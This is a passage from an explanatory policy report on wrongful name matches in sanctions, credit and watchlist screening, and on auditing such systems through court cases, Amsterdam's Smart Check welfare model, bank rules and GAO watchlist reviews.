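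The jury awarded her $50,000 in compensation and $750,000 in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $100,000. The appeals court upheld the reduced award and called the failure to compare birth dates "reprehensible".

### *TransUnion v. Ramirez*

After the verdict, TransUnion began requiring an exact match of first and last names and describing people as a "potential match". It still did not compare birth dates.

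In February 2011 Sergio Ramirez and his wife agreed on the price of a car at a Nissan dealership in California. His TransUnion credit report stated that his name "matches" one on OFAC's list. A salesman told him he was on a "terrorist list" and refused to sell to him, so his wife bought the car. Ramirez asked TransUnion for his file, and the copy it sent did not mention the alert. TransUnion told him in a separate letter that his name was a potential match, but did not explain how to dispute it. He canceled a trip to Mexico.

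He sued on behalf of the 8,185 people who had received a similar letter between January and July 2011. TransUnion could not confirm that any alert it had sold was correct. The jury awarded each class member $984.22 in damages set by the statute and $6,353.08 in punitive damages, more than $60 million in total. The appeals court reduced this to about $40 million.

In 2021 the Supreme Court reversed that ruling 5–4 (full opinion on FindLaw). To sue in federal court, a person must have standing, which requires a concrete harm. Congress can give people a right and let them sue over it, but the majority held that a violation of that right is not by itself a concrete harm.

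Both sides had agreed before trial that TransUnion sent 1,853 of the reports to potential creditors during those seven months. The majority compared the harm these people suffered to defamation and held that they could claim damages. The other 6,332 had the same false alert in their files, but nobody had proved that a business received it. Justice Brett Kavanaugh compared them to someone insulted in a letter that the writer leaves in a desk drawer.

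The 6,332 class members also argued that TransUnion might send out the alerts later. The majority held that a risk of future harm can support a request for a court order to prevent it, but not a claim for damages unless the risk itself causes a separate harm. There was also no evidence that the class members knew about the alerts.

Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, asked why it was speculative that a company in the business of selling credit reports would sell one. The class's claim covered 46 months, but the agreed figure covered only seven, during which 23 percent of the reports were sent to creditors. At the same steady rate, about three quarters of the remaining 6,332 people would have had a report sent in the other 39 months. That estimate is probably too high, since people tend to request their files when they are applying for credit. The majority took the argument seriously but wanted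 proof about particular people, which the class's lawyers could have tried to collect.

According to ACA International, a trade group for debt collectors, the eventual settlement covered only people whose alerts TransUnion admitted sending to a third party and people who could show that it had sent theirs.

### People who do not know they have a false flag

After *Ramirez*, someone with a false flag in a company's files generally cannot get damages in federal court until the company passes it on, and they may not learn of the flag before then. Anyone who finds one can use the dispute procedure, under which a credit bureau must investigate within 30 days and delete what it cannot verify. They may be unable to get a court order, because the Fifth Circuit held in 2000 that the act does not let consumers ask for one. Justice Clarence Thomas pointed out in his dissent that state courts do not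 have to follow the federal standing rules, so some of these cases could go there.

Another appeals court has since made the test for standing stricter. Marco Fernandez applied for an apartment in Maryland in 2018 after a deployment with the US Navy. The tenant-screening firm RentGrow reported him as a possible match with a Mexican man seven years older on the sanctions list kept by the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC). The property manager did not know what OFAC was and had not considered the alert. In *Fernandez v. RentGrow, Inc* (2024), Judge Rushing held that Fernandez had no standing to sue over the alert because nobody had read it and understood the accusation.

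This could be a serious obstacle when software reads the reports. If a landlord's program rejects an applicant because of an OFAC alert, a person might never read the alert. Losing the apartment would still be a concrete harm, but the applicant would have to show that the alert caused it. Only the landlord or the software company is likely to have that evidence.

### Sean Byrne

Comparing birth dates would have cleared Cortez, but that check is impossible when the list entry has no birth date. Sean Byrne describes being in that position in *The Other Sean Byrne Doesn't Exist* (2026). He writes that Apple refused him access that year to App Store Connect, the site developers use to publish apps, telling him that his details fully matched a restricted party on a government list. Apple already had his passport. He sent his driver's license and asked for a proper review, but had received no answer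 when he published his account in August.

He had dealt with such matches before. Nasdaq once halted his sale of some shares, and an employee phoned him to ask about an Irish company named Mac Aviation. He sent proof of his address and the sale went through. DHL asked for his passport before delivering a mounting pole, and again before forwarding a hat.

He reports that a search for his name on the government's Consolidated Screening List gives one result, a July 2009 Entity List entry with an address at Cloonmull House in County Sligo. OpenSanctions' copy of the government data matches. It lists a name, that address, the country and the Entity List code, under a category that can mean either a person or a company.

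Byrne traces the entry to a US prosecution over aircraft parts sold to Iran. In 2009 the Justice Department charged Mac Aviation, its owners Thomas and Sean McGuinn, and a commercial manager named Sean Byrne. The company was a father and son working from a cottage, who signed papers with invented names to make it look bigger. The revised indictment of 2010 no longer charged Sean Byrne and, according to Byrne, calls the name an alias more than fifteen times. The listed address was Thomas McGuinn's home.

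This is one man's account, and Apple's side is not public. Apple did not identify the entry and also mentioned other governments' lists, so the link to Sligo is his inference. It is a likely one, because Nasdaq asked about Mac Aviation.

Even a correct match would not always justify a refusal. The International Trade Administration publishes the combined list as an aid to screening and expects further checks when a name appears to match. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Lists of Parties of Concern* explains that a match can mean a ban, a license requirement or only a warning sign, depending on the list. The Sligo entry requires a license for exports. Apple could argue that giving someone its developer software is an export, but that would matter only if he were the person listed.

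No one is well placed to request the entry's removal, because the real Byrne is not on the list and the listed employee is invented. The officials who run the list could delete the entry themselves or note that the name is an alias of the McGuinns.

### Rights against private screeners

Several laws give customers rights against private firms, though most have exceptions for financial crime:

| Rule | What the customer gets | Limits in financial-crime cases |
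|---|---|---|
| US Fair Credit Reporting Act | Accurate reports, a copy of the file, and investigation of disputes | No exemption for sanctions alerts, but it does not cover a firm that screens its own customers |
| EU and UK data protection law | Access to personal data and correction of errors | Firms can withhold data that would reveal a suspicion report or harm an investigation |
| UK account-closure rules | 90 days' notice and specific reasons | Exceptions for suspected serious crime and closures that other laws require |
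| US executive order of August 2025 | Action by regulators against politically motivated closures | Sanctions and anti-money-laundering duties remain |
| EU payment services law | Notice of a refused payment, the reasons if possible, and how to correct a factual error | No notice if another law forbids it |

The Fair Credit Reporting Act would not have helped Byrne much, because it regulates companies that sell reports about people to others, and Apple, Nasdaq and DHL were each deciding about their own customer.

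European data protection law applies to a firm's own records. A customer can ask a bank for the data behind a refusal and require it to correct a note that wrongly describes her as a sanctioned person. The bank could still keep a record that its software raised an alert, since that is true, but it should add that the alert was wrong.

Britain changed its rules on closing bank accounts after Coutts closed Nigel Farage's account in 2023. The old rules require banks to give most customers two months' notice but no reasons. They still cover most existing customers, because the new rules apply only to contracts made since April 28, 2026. The new rules' exception for serious crime is likely to matter most to people whom software wrongly flags, since it usually flags them for suspected crime.

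The American order on "debanking", or denying people banking services, told regulators to act against banks that had dropped customers for their political or religious beliefs, or for lawful business that the bank disliked for political reasons. A bank that closes an account because it mistakes the customer for a trafficker has done neither. Customers who allege discrimination have also struggled in court. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Gueye v. People's United Bank* (2022) records that the Second Circuit ruled that year for a bank that had closed a woman's accounts and refused to reopen them. The Chamber had filed a brief in the case on what anti-money-laundering law requires of banks.

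EU payment rules may soon give banks more reason to stop payments. In November 2025 negotiators agreed on a regulation that would make payment firms cover customers' fraud losses if the firms fail to take proper precautions. That would protect fraud victims, but it would also make wrongly releasing a payment more expensive for firms than wrongly holding one.

### Requiring a second identifier

One proposal is to bar firms from refusing anyone based on a name match alone. The CFPB took roughly this view of credit bureaus in a 2021 opinion that it later withdrew. According to *Fair Credit Reporting Act Update* (2023), the CFPB did not promise that a bureau would avoid liability if it also compared birth dates. A bureau could therefore pay for better matching and still be sued.

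Compliance lawyers object that many list entries have nothing to compare besides a name. Export Law Blog describes how the video game company Epic blocked a man named Khan because his name matched an entry on OFAC's list. Epic proposed comparing billing addresses as well, but the entry had no address. The blog concludes that a person, not software, has to settle such cases. Another objection is that shops would have to collect birth dates even for small purchases such as a hat, and listed people could lie about theirs.

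A workable rule would have to cover list entries with no identifier besides a name. Once the customer has shown identification, it could let the firm go ahead unless something besides the name matches. Some listed people would get through, but a name alone, especially a common one, is very weak evidence. The government could reduce the problem by completing or deleting such entries, as OFAC began to do in 2026.

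### A non-match that travels with the person

Byrne had to prove who he was to each company separately. If one firm in 20 wrongly upheld a match like his, someone who dealt with 20 firms would have a 64 percent chance of at least one wrong refusal. A record of the first successful check, which other firms could rely on, would avoid most of this.

Firms already keep their own records of false matches. Winston & Strawn's *Guidance on False Hit Lists as a Compliance Tool* (2015) describes the guidance OFAC issued on these "false hit lists" in October 2015. Once a firm decides that an alert is wrong, its software can stop raising it. The clearance applies only within that firm, and it has to lapse if the list entry or the customer's details change.

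Air travel shows how one clearance can apply at every company. Byrne recalls that in 2006 *60 Minutes* found 12 American men named Robert Johnson who had trouble boarding flights. The name was a convicted plotter's alias, and airline staff had no birth date to check. TSA has since taken over watchlist matching from the airlines, so every airline gets a result that accounts for a traveler's redress number.

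Sanctions screening has no central office that clears people for every firm. A bank that relied on another firm's clearance would still be liable if that clearance was wrong, so its lawyers would probably insist on repeating the check. If firms did accept each other's clearances, a listed person who obtained a false one could use it at all of them, and a shared register of people who resemble terrorists would be damaging if it leaked. A signed record kept by the customer would avoid the need for a register. It could state which passport the firm compared with which list entry, when, and which details differed. The next firm could verify the record in a minute instead of starting again.

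EU law already has a similar rule for instant payments in euros. Banks must check their own customers against the EU's sanctions lists at least once a day, instead of checking both parties at each payment. The bank that knows the customer's birth date therefore does the matching, and other banks rely on the result. The rule doesn't extend to American or national lists.

### Safe harbors for careful clearing

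A safe harbor would protect a firm from penalties for a missed match if the firm had compared the details properly and kept a record. OFAC already considers the quality of a firm's compliance program when it sets a penalty, but a good program does not guarantee that the firm will avoid one.

The break-even calculation for alerts also shows how much the two kinds of liability matter. *M* is still the expected cost of a missed match, and *L*, the firm's cost of refusing an innocent customer, replaces the cost of a review. The firm accepts a customer when the chance of a real match is below *L* / (*L* + *M*). With made-up costs, the results are:

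| Situation | *M* | *L* | The firm accepts if the chance of a real match is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $200,000 | $50 | 0.025% |
| Safe harbor | $20,000 | $50 | 0.25% |
| Compensation for wrongly refused customers | $200,000 | $5,050 | 2.5% |
| Both | $20,000 | $5,050 | 20% |

At present, the firm in this example would turn away a customer who was 99.9 percent certain to be innocent. With both changes, it would accept someone with a one-in-six chance of being on the list, which no sanctions authority would tolerate. The authority could prevent this by limiting the safe harbor to cases in which a reliable detail, such as a passport number or birth date, conflicts with the entry. The safe harbor would then protect staff who clear someone like Cortez, but not staff who guess.

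Firms would welcome protection from penalties more than a duty to compensate customers. They argue that such a duty would let someone who really is on the list use the threat of a lawsuit to make a bank hesitate, and a freeze only works if it is quick. To limit this risk, the duty could begin only after the customer had supplied identification and the firm had had a few days to check it. An OFAC safe harbor from penalties would do little for a bank that operates in several countries, because British and EU authorities could still penalize it for the same missed match.

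## What appeal and audit standards would have to check

A safe harbor for careful firms works only if someone can tell which firms are careful. Complaints and appeals are evidence only of the errors that people contested. Suppose an agency blocks 1,000 people, 600 of them wrongly, and 50 appeal and 45 win. The agency can truthfully report that it found errors in 4.5 percent of its blocks, while a critic can truthfully report that 90 percent of appeals succeeded. The actual error rate is 60 percent, and 555 people remain wrongly blocked.

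Many people never appeal because they never received a letter or could not tell what to dispute. When Michigan reviewed fraud findings that nobody had appealed, it reversed seven in ten.

### Checking cases that nobody appealed

To find the real error rate, an auditor has to reinvestigate randomly chosen cases, preferably without knowing the original result. This is fairly easy to do for cases where people were blocked. If 60 of 100 randomly chosen blocks turn out to be wrong, the true share of wrong blocks is probably between 50 and 70 percent. That range is wide, but it shows that 4.5 percent is far too low.

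The auditor also needs a sample of the alerts that staff cleared, to see whether they let real matches through, and a sample of people the software never flagged. The last group is the hardest to check because real targets are so rare in it. If a share *p* of cases are errors, the chance that a random sample of *n* cases contains none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance at 5 percent gives, to a close approximation,

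*p* = 3 / *n*

An auditor who finds no errors in 300 cases can be 95 percent confident only that the error rate is below about 1 percent, a calculation statisticians call the rule of three. This assumes the auditor recognizes every error. If auditors notice only half of them, the limit doubles to about 2 percent.

At the bank with 1,000,000 customers and 50 listed people, the software did not flag about 990,000 customers, two or three of whom were on the list. If the bank checked 300 of these customers and found no one on the list, that result would be consistent with as many as 9,900 missed people. To lower that figure to ten, the bank would have to check about 300,000 and again find no one.

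The bank can look for missed targets with less work in two other ways. It can plant invented customers based on real list entries, as Huyut did, and count how many the software flags. It can also review records that scored just below the threshold, where missed matches are most likely.

Similar checks can show whether a threshold is too low. Suppose a bank wants to raise its alert threshold from 80 to 85. Staff review 1,000 past alerts that scored between the two and find no true match, but the chance of a true match could still be 0.3 percent. At the costs assumed earlier, an alert is worth reviewing if that chance is above 1 in 10,000. The bank would need about 30,000 such alerts without a true match to justify the change. If a safe harbor cut the cost of a missed match to a tenth, about 3,000 would be enough.

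An overall error rate can hide a much higher rate for one group. If only 30 of the 300 sampled cases involve people with Arabic names and auditors find no errors among them, the error rate for that group could still be about 10 percent. Auditors therefore have to sample small groups more heavily. They also have to choose which error rate to compare across groups.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair fraud model shows how much that choice matters. When someone in the city applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators, who may demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a machine-learning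 model that would do the caseworker's first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of those cases.

The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets, earlier benefits and the number of registered addresses, and left out gender, nationality and age. The model's design let staff see how each fact affected the score. An application that scored above 0.56 was flagged for investigation. According to Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the official public entry for the system, one employee then checked whether the flag was justified, another investigated, and a third made the decision.

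A council of benefit recipients and advocates opposed the project, arguing that processing everyone's data was disproportionate because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. The city removed variables the council thought discriminatory, including age, but went ahead.

It first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Specialists reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an audit by a group of investigative journalists, gives four measures for the first model:

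| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures but harder on Dutch applicants by the last, since a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. The figures imply that about 47 percent of Dutch applicants and 60 percent of non-Dutch applicants had something worth investigating. When groups differ like this, an imperfect model cannot equalize every measure. If it caught 70 percent of the problem cases and flagged 30 percent of the rest in both groups, about 33 percent of the flags on Dutch applicants would be wrong, compared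 with 22 percent of those on non-Dutch applicants.

The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, non-Western applicants were almost twice as likely as Western ones to be wrongly flagged. The city also tested its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that they, by contrast, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

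The developers then gave less weight in training to past cases in which non-Western applicants had made errors, and more weight to cases in which they had made none. They did the reverse for Western applicants. In tests this nearly closed the gap. It also widened the gap between parents and people without children, which the city had not measured.

In 2023 Amsterdam used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model led to more investigations than before and was hardly better at finding problem cases. The bias had also reversed, with women now 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged and Dutch applicants faring worse than others. The city reported on openresearch.amsterdam that the model seemed to work better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias test was inconclusive.

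The disagreement may have arisen partly because the city had little to compare the model with. Lighthouse Reports found that Smart Check had replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, although the Pulitzer Center article describes caseworkers reviewing the same applications. The sample was also small. If half the applicants were women and one in ten applicants was wrongly flagged, a 22 percent gap would mean wrong flags for about 88 women and 72 men. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five, so the city was probably right that it could not tell.

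The model's training data was also unrepresentative. More than half of the past investigations in it had found something, while in practice caseworkers flagged about 7 percent of people. Lighthouse Reports concluded that the threshold was too low, which the city could easily have fixed, but that the bias was a harder problem.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project because he could not rule out discrimination. The project manager had wanted another 12 months of testing. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consulting firm. It then went back to relying on its caseworkers, although its own test had shown they were biased. By June 2025 it had repeatedly postponed a promised report on that bias.

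Stopping was reasonable given the evidence, and far better than what happened with Robodebt. But the city held the software to a standard it did not apply to its staff. An audit that covers only the model can send everyone back to a process that is no fairer than the model.

### Standards for systems that people can contest

Landau and colleagues avoid that mistake by defining a "system" to include the people, policies and data around the software. Their 17 recommendations followed a workshop in January 2024 with officials, technology companies, academics and advocates. The recommendations draw on the law professor Danielle Citron's article "Technological Due Process" (2008), which argued that 20th-century procedures could not cope with automated government decisions. Citron worried that programmers change the rules when they translate them into code, without the public debate a new rule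 would normally require. Robodebt's income averaging is a clear example.

Several of the recommendations apply before an agency makes any decisions. Landau and colleagues want the agency to tell the public that it is considering an automated system, consult the people affected, and test the system on real cases without leaving anyone in the test worse off than under the old process. The agency should always consider not using the technology, and should keep a way to withdraw it later. Amsterdam did most of this. They also recommend a redesign if the rate of challenges is high. That is sensible, but a low rate is weak evidence that a system works well when so few people appeal.

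Other recommendations concern the appeal itself. The software's criteria must never replace the legal criteria. If the legal test for a treatment is medical necessity, the patient must be able to show it with facts the program ignored. Officials who hear appeals should learn how automated systems make mistakes. Contractors should not be able to use trade secrecy to block a challenge. This last recommendation goes further than the judge in the Houston teachers' case, who would have let the company keep its secret as long as the district stopped using the scores.

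None of this is binding. Landau and colleagues asked the federal government to build binding standards on a 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. An agency or legislature that wanted to apply the recommendations to lists and fraud blocks could turn them into requirements that an auditor can test:

| Requirement | Test |
|---|---|
| Log the data, list version, software version, threshold and reviewer for every decision | Rerun 50 old cases and see whether the result is the same |
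| Give reasons specific to the case | Show the letter to an outsider and ask what fact would change the result |
| Set deadlines, with a consequence for missing them | Measure how long unresolved appeals have been open |
| Suspend the harm during an appeal where possible | Count the people who lost money before their appeal ended |
| Correct every copy and every linked person | Take 50 successful appeals and look those people up in each database that received the record |

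The test for deadlines uses open appeals because the average time taken to close appeals can be misleading. An agency that settles 90 easy appeals in a month each and leaves 10 hard ones open for two years can report an average of one month.

Suspending the harm during an appeal is simple for benefits, since an agency can keep paying and reclaim the money if the claimant loses. It is much harder for sanctions, because a listed person could move the money abroad within hours. The authority can still release enough for rent and food, and a bank that doubts one payment can hold only that payment. A fair rule would shorten the deadline for deciding an appeal when the authority can suspend less of the harm. Someone who cannot use any of their money needs an answer in days, while a claimant still receiving benefits can wait some months.

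To test corrections, the auditor should also rerun the software after the agency clears someone. This would show whether marks left on the person's associates raise a new alert against that person, as in the earlier chain of three accounts.

### Audit duties for banks

Banks already have some audit duties, but these mostly concern the risk to the bank or the sanctions program. Part 504 of the New York financial regulator's rules, reproduced by Justia, requires the banks and money transmitters it covers to test their sanctions filters from end to end, before and after installation. The tests cover the matching logic, the incoming data and the results. Firms must keep checking whether their thresholds suit their risks, document how the filter is meant to work, and record any area that needs material improvement so that the regulator can inspect the records. They must also certify compliance,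 as WilmerHale's *NYDFS Issues Final Rule Requiring Certification of Compliance with AML Transaction Monitoring* (2016) explains. Federal regulations at the time did not expressly require sanctions filtering, although examiners expected it, according to Clifford Chance's *The New York Department of Financial Services Finalizes Regulation Clarifying Transaction Monitoring* (2016).

Part 504's stated aim is to stop forbidden transactions, and its testing provisions do not expressly require a firm to count the customers it stops by mistake. A filter with a very low threshold could therefore arguably pass. The regulator could close this gap by requiring firms to test their filters on both listed people and innocent people with the same names, and to report how many of each the filter stopped.

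Federal bank regulators, by contrast, loosened their guidance on model risk in April 2026, replacing the 2011 version and a 2021 statement that applied it to anti-money-laundering systems. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends "effective challenge", in which experts with enough independence and influence to force changes examine each model. It also recommends outcomes analysis, which compares a model's output with what really happened. For a fraud model, that would mean checking how many of the payments it stopped were legitimate.

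Supervisors will not criticize banks just for ignoring the guidance, though they may if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, which makes it easy to overlook a customer who could not pay the rent.

The guidance also excludes programs that only follow fixed rules, unless they are based on a statistical, economic or financial theory. It excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are changing so quickly. The fixed date rule and the language models in Huyut's test would probably both fall outside it, even though he showed that each makes mistakes worth measuring. Banks themselves are supposed to choose suitable controls for the excluded tools.

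| | New York's Part 504 | Federal guidance of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Binding? | Yes | No |
| Covers rule-based name matching? | Yes | Probably not |
| Covers language models that match names? | Yes | No |
| Covers fraud scores? | Only in monitoring for money laundering and similar crimes | Yes, if a statistical model produces them |
| Expressly requires a count of innocent customers stopped? | No | No |

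The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced in April that regulators would soon ask for information on banks' use of AI (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026). In Europe, the AI Act's testing and logging requirements for high-risk systems do not start until December 2027 and will not cover simple matching.

### Audits of the terrorist watchlist

GAO's 2025 review is the most detailed recent audit of the US watchlist's procedures. GAO made 24 recommendations to seven agencies and published all but four, which agencies considered sensitive. The agencies that commented agreed with all the recommendations addressed to them. By August 2025, agencies had carried out only one of the 24, a recommendation that an intelligence office at DHS monitor how quickly it handles redress inquiries.

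Twelve of the 20 published recommendations concern time limits or whether agencies meet them. The Threat Screening Center, for example, is supposed to review the records of US persons twice a year, and GAO wanted it to track whether those reviews happen on schedule. Two other recommendations would help people like Saadiq Long, the veteran who says TSA denied him credentials to drive a truck. Under them, when someone appeals a decision based on the watchlist, the center would ask the agencies for updated evidence and, where appropriate, reconsider the listing itself.

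None of the published recommendations calls for testing a random sample of records to see whether the evidence meets the reasonable suspicion standard. The one closest to an accuracy check would have the National Counterterrorism Center review its nominations of US persons every year. Meeting every deadline would not show that the list was accurate, because a fast process can still confirm a bad listing.

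The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's January 2025 report, which Just Security read as a case for a major overhaul, also recommended better metrics, annual reports and the purging of outdated records. The share of sampled records that fail the standard would be a more useful metric than the size of the list or the number of matches at airports, which can both rise without the list becoming more accurate. An agency could purge old records by letting each entry expire unless an analyst renews it with reasons, which would also help if the agency lacks the staff to search for outdated files.

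The Terrorist Watchlist Data Accuracy and Transparency Act is a House bill introduced in August 2025, according to BillTrack50. LegisTrack's summary says DHS would have to check each nomination for errors before submitting it, audit its nominations of US persons every year, and audit a random selection of all its nominations every month. If an audit found a problem, DHS would have 24 hours to notify the FBI and the counterterrorism center, according to PolicyRisk. Congress would receive yearly counts of the corrections, but it would also need the number of nominations audited to calculate an error rate.

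The bill covers only nominations by DHS, though many come from the FBI and intelligence agencies, and it would have DHS audit its own work.

In a later review, GAO also recommended that the FBI find out how consistently state and local police report encounters with people on the watchlist. Without complete reports, nobody can count how often police at a traffic stop confuse someone with a listed person.

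### Who can audit a secret list

The FBI's argument for secrecy applies to audits too, since a published file could expose an informant. But an auditor can publish an error rate without naming anyone or telling a terrorist anything useful. Suppose cleared reviewers drew 300 records at random from the files of about 6,000 US persons and found that 30 did not meet the standard. They could report that between 400 and 800 of the 6,000 were probably on the list without sufficient grounds.

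The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board could have run such a sample, because its members can see classified material. It normally has five members and needs three for a quorum. After the dismissals of January 2025 it had one, Beth Williams, a Republican. Williams has defended a policy the board adopted in October 2024, which lets staff, with her approval, publish reports on projects the board opened while it had a quorum.

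The first major test of the policy came in April 2026, when the staff published a largely favorable report on a surveillance law, Section 702. Critics objected that a single member had approved it. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) quotes one who called it a "BethCLOB report", a play on the board's initials. The staff may have been careful, but a board with members from both parties could have recorded a dissent, as it did over confirming Selectee status. The board also seems unable to vote to open a new watchlist audit until it has a quorum again. According to James's *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (2026), an appeals court was still considering in November 2026 whether the president could lawfully fire two of the members without cause.

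GAO is better protected because it works for Congress, although the president nominates its head. The Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Nominations* lists Eric Ueland as the nominee for that post at a November 2026 hearing. Judges can also read secret files, but only in the cases people bring, so they see the same unrepresentative selection as any appeals body.

Amsterdam used another method that might suit secret systems. Data protection law prevented the city from handing over applicants' records, so Lighthouse Reports designed the tests, the city ran them on its own computers, and Lighthouse received only totals. The journalists had to trust the city's figures, though they found no sign of tampering. The city could not fully reproduce its earlier results, partly because it could not recreate the original split between training and test data. Good logs would have prevented that problem.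 For a watchlist, an outsider with a security clearance should choose the sample, since an agency that chose its own could pick its best files.

### Cost, privacy and gaming

Agencies and firms object that audits are expensive. If re-examining a case takes two hours, a sample of 300 cases takes 600 hours, or about 17 weeks of one person's time. The necessary sample hardly grows with the size of the system, so this would be a trivial expense for a tax authority with millions of claimants but a real burden for a small bank with a few hundred alerts a year. Small firms could share a set of planted test customers or, if they use the same vendor's software with similar settings, rely on shared tests of that software.

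Random checks also intrude on people whom nobody suspects, because an agency can't find out how many unflagged claimants are cheating without checking some who are not. The intrusion is easier to justify if the sample is small, staff begin with records they already have, and payments continue during the check.

Another worry is that criminals would learn from published results. They could do little with the knowledge that 60 percent of a bank's blocks are wrong, but they could exploit a breakdown of missed matches. If a bank found that its filter often missed Turkish spellings of Arabic-origin names, as fuzzy matching did in Huyut's test, a listed person could use such a spelling to avoid detection. The bank should therefore give that result to its regulator and fix the filter before anyone publishes the result.

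Agencies can also manipulate the measures used to judge them. An agency judged by how many appeals succeed could make appealing harder for everyone, and one judged by precision could raise its threshold and miss more real cases. Publishing precision, misses among planted cases and waiting times together makes this harder, because readers could see if one figure improved at the expense of another. Undecided cases should be reported separately, because they made HMRC's early results look very different from its later ones.

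Landau and colleagues also warn that AI could flood agencies with public comments. It could do the same with appeals, and an agency might have to hear thousands of machine-written ones, some from people with no case. The agency could ask each person for one specific fact or document that contradicts the stated reasons, which an innocent person can usually provide if the notice was clear. If the notices were vague, the agency would have no fair way to sort the appeals.
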